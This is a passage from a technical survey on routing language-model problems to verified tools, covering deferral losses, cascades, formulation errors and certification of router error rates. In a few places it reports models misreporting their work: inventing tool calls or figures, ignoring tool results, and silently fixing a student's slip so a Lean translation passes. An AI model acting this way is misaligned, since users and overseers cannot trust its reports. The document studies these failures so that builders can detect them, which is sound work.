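Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first to be Bayes-consistent for problems with more than two possible answers. Three years later, Mozannar and colleagues constructed a simple case where a perfect linear pair exists but this loss and every other existing method failed to find a good one. They proposed a loss that succeeds there, but could neither prove nor disprove that it was Bayes-consistent. Mao and colleagues answered that question in 2024 with a family of losses that has all three properties for one expert. Their 2025 paper extends the guarantees to several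 experts and to two-stage training, in some cases under extra assumptions. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes that work as the most general consistency analysis of deferral its authors know of.

None of these guarantees gives the error rate of a particular router. Bayes-consistency describes a limit with enough data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule, and a linear probe trained on 900 problems is far from that limit. An H-consistency bound does apply to a limited class, but it concerns average loss and is useful only if training has brought the surrogate loss close to its minimum. A consistent loss can still produce a router that is wrong about the next problem, or about most problems of a kind missing from the training set. (Finite-sample guarantees need a separate calibration set.)

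A consistent loss can also train badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that with several experts, Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives extra weight to cases that many experts get right. If six of eight experts are right about a case, it has seven times the usual influence on training, although such cases tend to be easy. One earlier fix rewards a single correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist that is rarely needed can end up scored too low to be chosen. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately. In their experiments, this was the only method that stayed stable as they added experts. An agent with many tools has the same problem, since most of its tools may be able to handle the easy cases.

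### Training a router for a finished model

With a finished model and only one tool, training can be much simpler. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, show that it reduces to ordinary classification if calls are free:

1. Run both routes on every training problem.
2. Discard the problems on which both routes are right or both are wrong, because the choice makes no difference there.
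3. Label each remaining problem with the route that was right, and train any standard classifier on these labels.

If the company's misstatements fall evenly, this leaves 1,160 of the 10,000 problems: 980 that the tool repairs and 180 that it spoils.

When calls cost something, the discarded problems matter again, because calling the tool for a problem that both routes solve is a waste. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) provides a label the builder can use here. The label is 1 if only the tool route is right, −1 if only the unaided model is right, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value for a problem is q(x) − p(x), so the router should learn to predict it and call the tool when the prediction exceeds c. Over all the company's problems, the label averages (980 − 180)/10,000 = 0.08, which matches the difference between the tool route's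 98% accuracy and the model's 90%.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, the model answers first, and the system calls the next stage only if confidence in that answer is low. The router can use evidence from the answer, such as the probabilities of its words, but the company pays for an unaided answer to every problem. Like sampling several answers, a cascade therefore suits slow tools better than fast ones such as a calculator.

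Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when the first model's confidence is enough. Assuming that the confidence is accurate, it works as well as the best rule if ranking problems by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p(x) − q(x). This holds whenever q is constant, which includes the case of a second stage that is always right. They also identify three situations in which confidence can fail:

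- *The second stage is a specialist.* Low confidence then sends it problems that it handles even worse than the first model does.
- *Some labels are random.* Neither stage can predict them, so the extra calls achieve nothing.
- *The mix of cases changes after training.* Confidence that was accurate on the old mix may mislead on the new one.

They demonstrated the first failure with a general image classifier backed by a larger one trained on dog pictures and only a small share of the other images. Deferring based on the first classifier's confidence alone sent the specialist many pictures without dogs. They also trained a small network to predict, from the first classifier's outputs, when the second would do better. This network sent mainly dog pictures to the specialist, and the results were more accurate. It had almost no advantage when the second classifier had trained on all the images,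 and it could overfit badly when the specialist's strengths were less clear-cut. If nothing in the first classifier's output predicts the second's errors, a learned rule can do no better than confidence. A company whose misstatements look random from the outside therefore loses little by using a plain confidence threshold.

Bouchard (2026) tested these ideas in *Is Escalation Worth It?* on eight language models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, using five benchmarks and nine deferral scores. For each budget, Bouchard chose the best pair of models and the best threshold on one set of questions, measured accuracy on another, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table shows how many percentage points the cascade gained over the best single model for the same budget. The last two columns use the same input, a numerical summary of the question and answer, but different training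 labels.

| Benchmark | Best of five word-probability scores | Trained to predict whether the first model is right | Trained to predict the benefit of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

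Training on benefit added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks. But word probabilities, which need no training, were best on two benchmarks and close behind on the other three, although picking the best of five scores after the fact slightly overstates their performance. Word probabilities are therefore a reasonable default, and a builder who trains a score should train it on benefit. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model failed to raise accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

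Bouchard also explains why a confidence score with a high AUROC can disappoint. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the two stages, and let A₁ and A₂ be the AUROCs with which the first model's confidence predicts whether each stage is right. Compared with passing on the same number of problems at random, and averaged over all possible numbers, the gain in accuracy is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

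Suppose two language models are right 60% and 70% of the time, and the score predicts whether each is right with an AUROC of 0.8 because both find the same questions hard. The gain is only 0.072 − 0.063 = 0.009, or 0.9 points. For the company, with a₁ at 90% and the same AUROC of 0.8, the first term is 0.027. If misstatements are unrelated to the model's confidence, A₂ is ½, the second term is zero, and the company gains the full 2.7 points. A verified tool is therefore a good second stage as long as the problems that are hard to solve are not also hard to formulate.

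In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) score each prompt by the chance that a stronger model would disagree with the weak model's answer, minus the chance that the stronger model would disagree with itself on a second try, instead of predicting correctness. When at most 40% of prompts could go to the stronger model, this score did better than the exact probability that the weak answer was wrong, because the stronger model may also fail where the weak model does. Training the score needs no answer key. A company could similarly label its training problems by whether the unaided answer matches the tool's, though some labels would be wrong where the model misstated the problem.

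*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a study of biology research questions, found that deferral rules based on the model's output brought only small and uncertain gains when all methods had the same budget.

### Rules that collapse or go stale

A trained rule can learn never to defer. Mozannar and Sontag saw this with an earlier loss that treats the predictor and expert as a mixture. As the predictor memorised its training images, its loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring did not reduce the loss. A router for a language model can fail the same way if it is trained on problems that were also in the model's training data, because the model will look more reliable on them than it is on new problems. The builder should train the router on problems the model has not seen.

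The opposite collapse, in which the system hands over every problem, can happen when training correctly minimizes a loss that leaves out the cost of a call. If the tool is always right and calls are free, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is lowest when "defer" has a share of ½. No other answer can have a larger share, so the system always defers. Adding the cost of a call to the loss fixes this. To catch either collapse, a builder can check what fraction of problems the router hands over and compare the router's net value with that of always calling and never calling.

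A rule can also become outdated when one of the partners changes. Mou and colleagues simulated human experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session of 50 images. For an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth image, a fixed rule gave a combined accuracy of 90.4%, while a rule with a separate learned threshold for each position in the session reached 93.8%. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working day, adapting the rule to the time of day raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so real gains may be smaller.

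Developers replace language models often, and a better model can produce worse results with an old router. Suppose the company's new model fails 500 problems, where the old model failed 1,000. The old model also failed 250 of those 500 and solved the other 250. The old router still hands over 90% of the old failures and 10% of everything else, so it catches 225 + 25 = 250 of the new model's failures and misses the other 250. With 36 misstatements among the router's 1,800 calls to the solver, the company gets 286 wrong answers, more than twice the 136 it had before the upgrade. The company should rerun its labelled problems and retrain the router with every new model. Retraining matters most for a probe, because its weights were fitted to the old model's activations.

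Between upgrades, the router's own record may not show a change. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when its expert has improved, because it sees the expert's results only on the cases it passes on. A company with a verified tool has the reverse problem, since nobody checks its answers to the problems it doesn't send to the tool. It can check a random tenth of those problems with the tool. After the upgrade in the example, these 820 extra calls would find about 25 wrong answers, compared with about 10 before, along with about 16 false alarms from misstated problems.

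## Stating the problem for the tool and using its answer

Even when a router is right to hand a problem to a tool, the user can get a wrong answer, because the answer depends on five steps and the tool's verification covers only one of them.

| Step | Example of a failure | Does the tool's verification cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The model sends a sum with fractions to a solver that handles only whole numbers | No |
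| Formulating the problem | "At least five hours" becomes "more than five hours" | No |
| Running the tool | The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for constraints that have a solution | Yes |
| Reading the result | The model takes "satisfiable" to mean "proved", when it only means "possible" | No |
| Reporting the result | The reply includes a figure that the tool never returned | No |

Suppose the company's model formulates 98% of problems correctly, reads 99% of results correctly and reports 99% of them correctly, with independent errors. The tool route succeeds about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99). If a call costs 5% of the value of a right answer, the router should hand over problems that the model has less than a 91% chance of solving alone. The threshold was 93% when formulation was the only source of error.

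The guarantee for running the tool also depends on whether the program that answers is the one that was verified. Agents often reach tools on other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 such tools over eleven weeks and found that 7 changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. They propose recording a trusted tool's answers to a bank of test inputs, then retesting the tool on a secret random selection of those inputs before relying on it. A company can avoid most of this problem by running the verified tool on its own machines.

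### An exact answer to a different question

A puzzle from the US law school admission test, used by Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, shows how one wrong word can change the answer. Six technicians each repair at least one of three types of machine: radios, televisions and VCRs (video recorders). The conditions are:

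1. Xena and exactly three of the others repair radios.
2. Yolanda repairs televisions and VCRs.
3. Stacy repairs no type that Yolanda repairs.
4. Zane repairs more types than Yolanda.
5. Wim repairs no type that Stacy repairs.
6. Urma repairs exactly two types.

The question is which of five pairs could repair exactly the same types. By conditions 2 and 4, Yolanda repairs only televisions and VCRs, and Zane repairs all three types. Stacy must therefore repair only radios, so Wim can't repair them. That makes Urma the fourth person who repairs radios, along with Xena, Stacy and Zane. Of the five pairs, only Urma and Xena could match.

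Now suppose the model translates condition 3 as "there is *some* type that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair", when it should have written "for *every* type". The new condition rules nothing out, because Yolanda doesn't repair radios anyway. The solver can now have Stacy and Urma both repair radios and televisions while Wim repairs VCRs. Substituting these values confirms that they satisfy every formal constraint. A program that prints the first possible pair will answer "Stacy and Urma", which is correct for the mistranslated puzzle but not for the original.

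In this case, Wim and Xena also become a possible match, so three of the five options pass. That is a clue, because the test has only one right answer. Questions outside an exam rarely come with such a clue.

Raza and Milic-Frayling's method catches the error with concrete examples. For each condition, the model writes one case that the condition should allow and one that it should forbid, and the solver tests both. Condition 3 should forbid Stacy and Yolanda from both repairing televisions. The faulty translation allows it, so the check fails. With GPT-4, now an old model, the method got 71.3% of 230 law school questions right, compared with 43.0% for an earlier solver-based system. It marked 21.7% of its answers as verified, and 94% of those were right, or 100% after the researchers corrected errors in the answer key. Only about 50 answers were marked as verified, which is too few to rule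 out an error rate of several percent.

### How often models misstate problems

*StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) divides formulation errors into two broad types. Either the model misreads the problem, or it understands the problem but makes a mistake in the formal language. Some mistakes in the formal language, such as a missing variable type, produce an error message, but a misreading usually doesn't.

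*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again. It produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 points of the 29.5-point difference were real errors. For example, one textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent left out the assumption that the matrices have inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix without one as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity, which makes the formal statement false.

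Lean's error messages improved the form of the statements more than their meaning. When the agent had no other tools, adding the messages raised the number of valid statements from 54 to 203 and the number of faithful ones from 45 to 127, so the number that were valid but unfaithful rose from 9 to 76. Of the runs with one or two steps, 82.9% ended in a faithful statement, compared with 11.5% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. A router can therefore treat a formulation that took many repairs as less likely to be faithful.

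Repairs can also hide the mistake that a user wants to find. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithful. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean rejected the first translation, and the model corrected the slip to make the translation pass.

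Newer models do much better on textbook mathematics. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the 227 statements. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections, they found only 4 translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge or flaws in the textbooks. The real error rate is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training.

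Harder or messier material produces more errors. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a system to translate engineering requirements into temporal logic, which describes the order of events. A solver found 86% of its outputs satisfiable, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation. Some of the others may have been reasonable readings of a vague requirement. The running example's 2% is therefore plausible for a current model on clearly worded problems, but optimistic for many others.

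### Detecting a wrong formulation

A solver can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. Formulas A and B are equivalent if "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both unsatisfiable, because then no case satisfies one without the other. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used this test to label translations as equivalent to a reference formula or not. They then measured how well other signals distinguished faithful translations from faulty ones.

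| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The solver's verdict | 0.500 |
| Translating back into plain language | 0.578 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.863 |
| A checker trained on labelled translations | 0.961 |

The figure for translating back comes from a smaller set, on which the trained checker scored 0.950. The figure for the verdict is 0.5 by design, because the researchers counted only faulty translations that gave the same verdict as the reference. For example, a satisfiable set of constraints can stay satisfiable when a "greater than" sign is reversed.

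The trained checker is a 27-billion-parameter language model that takes the problem and its translation as input and outputs "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes". It doesn't need the reference translation or the answer to the problem, and it still reached 0.955 on problems whose text was not in its training data. Using the score to decide where an agent should do more computation raised the accuracy of final answers by 11.3 points.

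Translating back does poorly because it can reproduce the original error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a version in which a model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then compares the two formulas. If the first formula leaves out a condition, an accurate English translation leaves it out too, and the second formula matches the first. The check therefore detects unstable translations better than wrong ones.

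Amrollahi and colleagues tried it on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, they agreed for up to 95%. But for about 16% of the rules that passed, a smaller language model rated the English version as unrelated to the original rule or in conflict with it. That model's ratings of legal text are imperfect, but they are more relevant than the agreement between formulas because they take the original wording into account. A builder who translates formulas back should have someone compare the result with the original.

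### Several formulations and abstention

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can then correct.
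2. Three models separately translate the chatbot's answer into logic.
3. A solver compares the three translations. If they disagree, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous.
4. If they agree, the solver tests whether the rules imply the answer, and the service approves the answer only if they do.

The researchers tested it on questions about 59 documents, without correcting the rules by hand.

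| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Right answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 169 |
| Share of approved answers that were right | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| "Soundness" | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Here "soundness" means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and also report recall, the share of correct answers approved. Requiring agreement cut recall from 28.0% to 14.9%. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). A buyer should ask what such a figure measures, because 85% of the correct answers in this test were not approved when agreement was required.

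The three translations were far from independent. A single translation let through 4.8% of the wrong answers. If the three failed independently at that rate, they would all fail on about one wrong answer in 9,000, but the service approved one in 56. One reason is that all three rely on the same translation of the policy, so an error in the translated rules affects all of them. Confusing wording can also mislead several models in the same way.

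Several hours of human corrections to the rules for an airline's refund policy reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 18 to none and raised right approvals from 11 to 20 of 44. The test was small, and the reviewers had used some of its questions while making the corrections. They also found gaps in the policy that comparing translations could not fill. For example, the policy offered a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one.

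A grammar can replace the extra models. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence from linguistic rules and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the system abstains. But a certified translation may not be the reading the user intended. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", which leaves open whether math students must work hard to succeed.

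Ganguly and colleagues also studied when a system should abstain. The probabilities a model assigned to its words were weak evidence of a faulty formulation, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.70. The researchers got better results by measuring how much the structure of the formal program varied when the model wrote it many times. Combining several such signals and abstaining on the least certain cases cut errors by 14% to 100%, depending on the task.

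Some systems avoid the danger of a bad translation by having the tool check something already formal. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model looks for a condition that stays true each time a program repeats a step. The system translates the model's reasoning into logic to find mistakes. A bad translation can waste an attempt, but it can't make a false condition pass, because the final check uses the program itself.

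### Ignored results and invented calls

A model can still ignore a correct result after the tool has run, and how often it does so depends on the subject. In tasks that Soni designed to expose this behavior, 17 models ignored the tool's result at a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The finance tasks asked for figures such as share prices, for which models often remember a value they could use instead of the tool's.

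A builder can detect these failures by comparing each reply with a log of the calls:

- If the reply gives a different value from the logged result, the model misread or ignored it.
- If the reply attributes a claim to the tool that isn't in the logged result, the model added it.
- If the reply mentions a call that isn't in the log, the call never happened.

The software that runs the tool has to write this log. A user can't tell whether a model's statement "I checked this with the solver" is true, and the model could make up a log too. Outsiders often lack such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

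Even an accurate report can mislead. Suppose every signal on a railway line passed its test. A solver can correctly derive that some signals passed, but most readers will assume others failed. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that such gaps between logic and ordinary inference are systematic. They suggest using language models to look for misleading conclusions in the solver's output, since these models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

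### Confidence after a tool call

The type of tool affects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Web search tends to make models overconfident, but running code can reduce the mismatch because it gives consistent feedback, *The Confidence Dichotomy* reports. In that paper, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the researchers then trained agents with a reward for calibration as well as accuracy. The improvement carried over from a simulated search engine to the live web and to mathematical problems.

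A solver gives consistent feedback, but only about the formal problem it receives. Unlike a program with a syntax error, which crashes, a solver with the wrong constraints returns a normal result. A model that has learned to trust successful runs could therefore be overconfident about the problems it misstated, so builders should calibrate its confidence against whether final answers are correct, not whether the tool ran successfully.

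Comparing the tool's answer with the model's unaided answer gives further evidence of whether the problem was stated correctly. Suppose the company gets both answers to all 10,000 problems, misstatements are equally common among the problems the model gets right and wrong unaided, and two wrong answers never coincide. The answers agree on 8,820 problems and are right on all of them. They disagree on 1,180, and the tool is right on 980 of these, or 83%. The other 200 are the misstated problems, so the company can find them all by rechecking the formulations of these 1,180 problems, about 12% of the total. Like a cascade, this comparison suits slow tools best.

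### Whether formulating is easier than solving

One could raise the circularity argument again here, because the model has to state the problem correctly to use the tool, and that might take the same understanding as solving it.

Stating a long multiplication problem for a tool is clearly easier than solving it, because the model only has to copy two numbers. An and colleagues give a less obvious case. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but only 25% if they pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and are sold in fives. The park also charges a $10 fee for processing the discount and a 10% tax. Can a senior with $35.40 get in during the low season? The visit costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits, so the answer is yes. Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly accepted the answer "no". Each rule is easy to state separately, and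 the solver can search the combinations.

The comparison by Ganguly and colleagues has striking cases on both sides.

| Model | Test | Right unaided | Right with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | ProofWriter | 40.6% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini | ProofWriter | 88.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | ProofWriter | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| o3-mini | FOLIO | 94.5% | 50.0% |

ProofWriter states all its facts and rules explicitly, which makes translation easier, while FOLIO uses more natural language about the real world. The solver's effect also depends on the model. On ProofWriter, it raised one model's score by 35 points and lowered another's by 45. A model that is good at solving problems may still be bad at formulating them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, two models built to prove theorems in Lean produced acceptable statements for only 5% to 6% of the textbook sentences, partly because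 they often ignored the instruction to state the theorem without proving it.

Stating a problem for the tool and solving it directly are therefore separate skills, and either can be harder, depending on the model and the type of problem. A builder should measure both on the same problems and count how often the model fails at both. If the model mostly misstates problems that it would also fail to solve on its own, always calling the tool can beat a router that calls it selectively.

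The argument also fails for checking a formulation. The trained checker and the tests with concrete examples both find errors without being given the right formulation or the answer. They work less well when the meaning of the words is unclear. No solver can work out whether the airline intended to refund passengers who flew after a five-hour delay, so the system should ask the airline.

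## Certifying the error rate of a router

To put an upper bound on how often its router keeps a problem that the model then gets wrong, a company needs a *calibration set*, a sample of problems with known outcomes that it held back from training. The consistency theorems don't supply this error rate, and a company can have a good signal, a trained router and a careful formulation step without knowing it.

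### From a calibration set to a bound

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the model, its prompt, the router's score and the list of thresholds to try.
2. Draw a random sample of the problems the company actually receives, let the model answer them unaided, and mark the answers.
3. For a given threshold, count the problems the router would keep (n) and the wrong answers among them (k).
4. From n and k, compute an upper bound on the error rate among all kept problems.
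5. Use the threshold only if its bound is within the target. If no threshold passes, certify nothing.

In *CopRoute*, Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) follow the same discipline when choosing which of several language models to call. They freeze every choice before looking at the calibration outcomes, and their program returns "NON-CERTIFIED" if no cutoff passes.

A verified tool can do most of the marking in step 2. But if misstatements are spread evenly, the tool would mark about 18 right answers as errors in a sample of 1,000. A 1% target corresponds to only 10 errors in that sample, so someone has to review the cases where the tool and the model disagree.

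The bound is easiest to derive when the sample contains no errors. If at least 1% of kept problems are wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is at most 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this is just under 5%. So if the company marks 299 kept problems and finds no error, it can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of kept problems are wrong. In general, for a target rate a and an accepted risk δ of a false certificate, the company needs

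n ≥ log δ / log(1 − a)

kept problems without an error. For a target of 0.1%, that means 2,995.

If the sample contains k errors, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate at which a sample of that size would have at least a 5% chance of containing k or fewer errors. Each error raises the number of kept problems the company has to mark to certify the same rate.

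| Errors found | Kept problems needed for 1% | Kept problems needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

A good router often fails a test on a small sample. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance of finding at least one error in 299 kept problems is 78%. With 1,049 kept problems and up to five errors allowed, the same router passes 57% of the time.

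The 95% describes the testing procedure, not any one certificate. If a company tests 100 routers that all miss the target, about five may pass, and all of those certificates will be false. The same problem arises when a router fails the test and its builder adjusts it and tries again. After five attempts with fresh samples, the chance that a bad router has passed at least once can reach 23%. Reusing the old sample is no better, because the builder has already seen which problems the router got wrong.

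### When a target is out of reach

No amount of calibration data helps if the score can't separate failures from successes well enough. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) derive the exact condition the score must meet. They studied routing between a large forest of decision trees and a single small tree, but the same algebra applies to routing between a language model and a tool.

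Let p be the share of problems that the model gets right unaided. Let s be the share of those that the router keeps, and u the share of the model's failures that it keeps. The error rate among kept problems is then

(1 − p)u / [(1 − p)u + ps].

Requiring this to be at most a, and rearranging, gives

s / u ≥ (1 − p)(1 − a) / (pa).

The router must therefore be at least this many times as likely to keep a problem the model gets right as one it gets wrong. For the company, p is 0.9, so a target error rate of 1% requires a factor of 0.099/0.009 = 11. The selective router keeps 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a factor of 9. The model gets 100 of the 8,200 kept problems wrong, an error rate of 1.22%, so the router misses the 1% target. A target of 0.1% requires a factor of 111.

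The company can raise the factor by making its threshold stricter, but this leads to more calls. The next table is again based on the assumptions that the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width and that misstatements are evenly distributed.

| Kept problems that are wrong | Factor | Calls | Wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22% (current threshold) | 9 | 1,800 | 136 |
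| 1% | 11 | about 2,040 | about 120 |
| 0.35% | 31 | about 3,560 | about 94 |
| 0.1% | 111 | about 5,740 | about 119 |

The error rate in the third row is far enough below 1% to make certification at that level likely. With a calibration set of about 1,630 problems, the router would keep about 1,049 and pass the five-error test 83% of the time. The last row has more wrong answers than the third because the router hands over another 2,200 problems, and the misstatements this adds outnumber the errors it prevents. The certificate covers only kept problems, so a company that tightens the target should count errors on both routes.

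Modeling the scores as bell curves also makes strict targets look easier than they are, because it implies that almost no failure scores like an easy success. If just 1% of the model's failures get the same range of scores as its successes, the router can't keep successes more than 100 times as often as failures. No threshold can then reach the factor of 111 needed for a 0.1% target, however well the score separates the other failures from the successes.

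AUROC gives a rougher test of feasibility. As the threshold loosens, the pairs (u, s) trace out the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The curve is *concave* if its slope never increases, which means that each loosening adds problems of equal or worse quality than the last. Write C for the required factor, when it is more than 1. If a concave curve never reaches the factor C, it stays below the line s = Cu until that line hits 1, so the area under it is less than

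1 − 1/(2C).

An AUROC of at least this value therefore guarantees that some threshold works. For the company, this value is about 0.955 for a target of 1% and 0.995 for a target of 0.1%. The best When2Tool probe has an AUROC of 0.96, which is between the two.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bell-curve router in the table has an AUROC of 0.965 and can still reach 0.1%, because its most confident decisions are very reliable. In one setting that Uddin and colleagues tested, the sufficient AUROC was 0.76, but routing succeeded on average with 0.57. The paper's additional formula for how many problems a router can keep is unreliable, because its proof reverses an inequality. For the company, with an AUROC of 0.965 and a target of 1%, the formula gives at least 93% of problems, but even a perfect router could keep only the 9,000 successes and 90 failures, or 91%.

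*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that, whatever score the router uses, it must hand over at least (e − a)/(1 − a) of all problems, where e is the model's error rate and a is the error rate allowed on the problems the model keeps. For the company, this is 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%.

Kotte also tried to certify six open models on eight sets of tasks, such as extracting names and answering trivia, with up to six confidence scores and targets from 5% to 20%. The most sensitive of three tests certified only 80 of 716 combinations. On one set of questions, where the models were wrong about 80% of the time, none of the tests certified anything. But over five random splits of the data, only one of 409 certified thresholds had an error rate above its target on the test problems.

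### The order of testing

A builder usually wants the loosest threshold that meets the target, because it saves the most calls. But each test can wrongly pass a bad threshold up to 5% of the time, so trying many thresholds and using whichever passes raises that risk. One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%, and a threshold then needs 597 kept problems without an error to pass, up from 299.

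*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this extra cost:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, list the thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Test the strictest one at the full 5% level.
3. If it passes, test the next one.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The proof needs only one test, the one for the first threshold on the list whose true error rate is above the target. To end up with any bad threshold, the procedure must pass this test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. Kotte points out that the argument works even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

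The strictest threshold must keep enough problems to have a chance of passing. Kotte requires at least 20, which is too few for a target of 1%, since even 298 without an error would fail. Starting at 299 is also risky. If the true error rate on the kept problems is 0.2%, there is a 45% chance of finding at least one error, which would end the procedure with nothing certified. Starting at 1,049 kept problems would reduce the risk of certifying nothing to about 2%. The builder can choose the starting point by counting how many problems each threshold keeps, as long as nobody looks at whether the answers were right.

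The algorithm of Uddin and colleagues runs in the opposite direction, starting with the loosest threshold and continuing past each failure until a threshold passes. The paper justifies this by citing fixed-sequence testing, but that theorem covers a procedure that stops at the first failure. Continuing past failures gives bad thresholds more chances to pass. Suppose three thresholds keep 300, 3,000 and 30,000 calibration problems, and all have a true error rate just above the target. Most of the problems in each larger set are new, so the three results are nearly independent, and the chance that at least one threshold passes is close to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

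The paper's results are consistent with this fault. At an accepted risk of 10%, the error rate among kept cases exceeded a 10% target for 7 of 34 certificates (21%) and a 5% target for 36%. For looser targets of 20% and 30%, the figures were 12% and 7%. But the order of testing may not be the only cause. These percentages leave out every time the algorithm kept nothing, which raises the share of false certificates among the rest. The test sets also had only about 300 cases each, so some of the apparent failures are due to chance.

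Kotte reports that an earlier version of the paper's software made this mistake, searching all the thresholds without the stopping rule. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which switches a model between long reasoning and direct answers, stops at the first failure even if a later threshold would pass. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to groups of problems but takes the largest threshold that passes.

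A correct version has worked well in practice. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used language models to judge which of two summaries people would prefer. They wanted at least 90% agreement with people on the pairs the models judged, and accepted a 10% risk of missing that target. They calibrated the threshold on 500 labelled pairs, starting from the strictest value and using the exact binomial bound. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and judged 55.7% of the pairs. When they instead used the loosest threshold that kept a single model's observed error rate within the target, with no allowance for chance, the success rate was between 47.5% and 79.0%.

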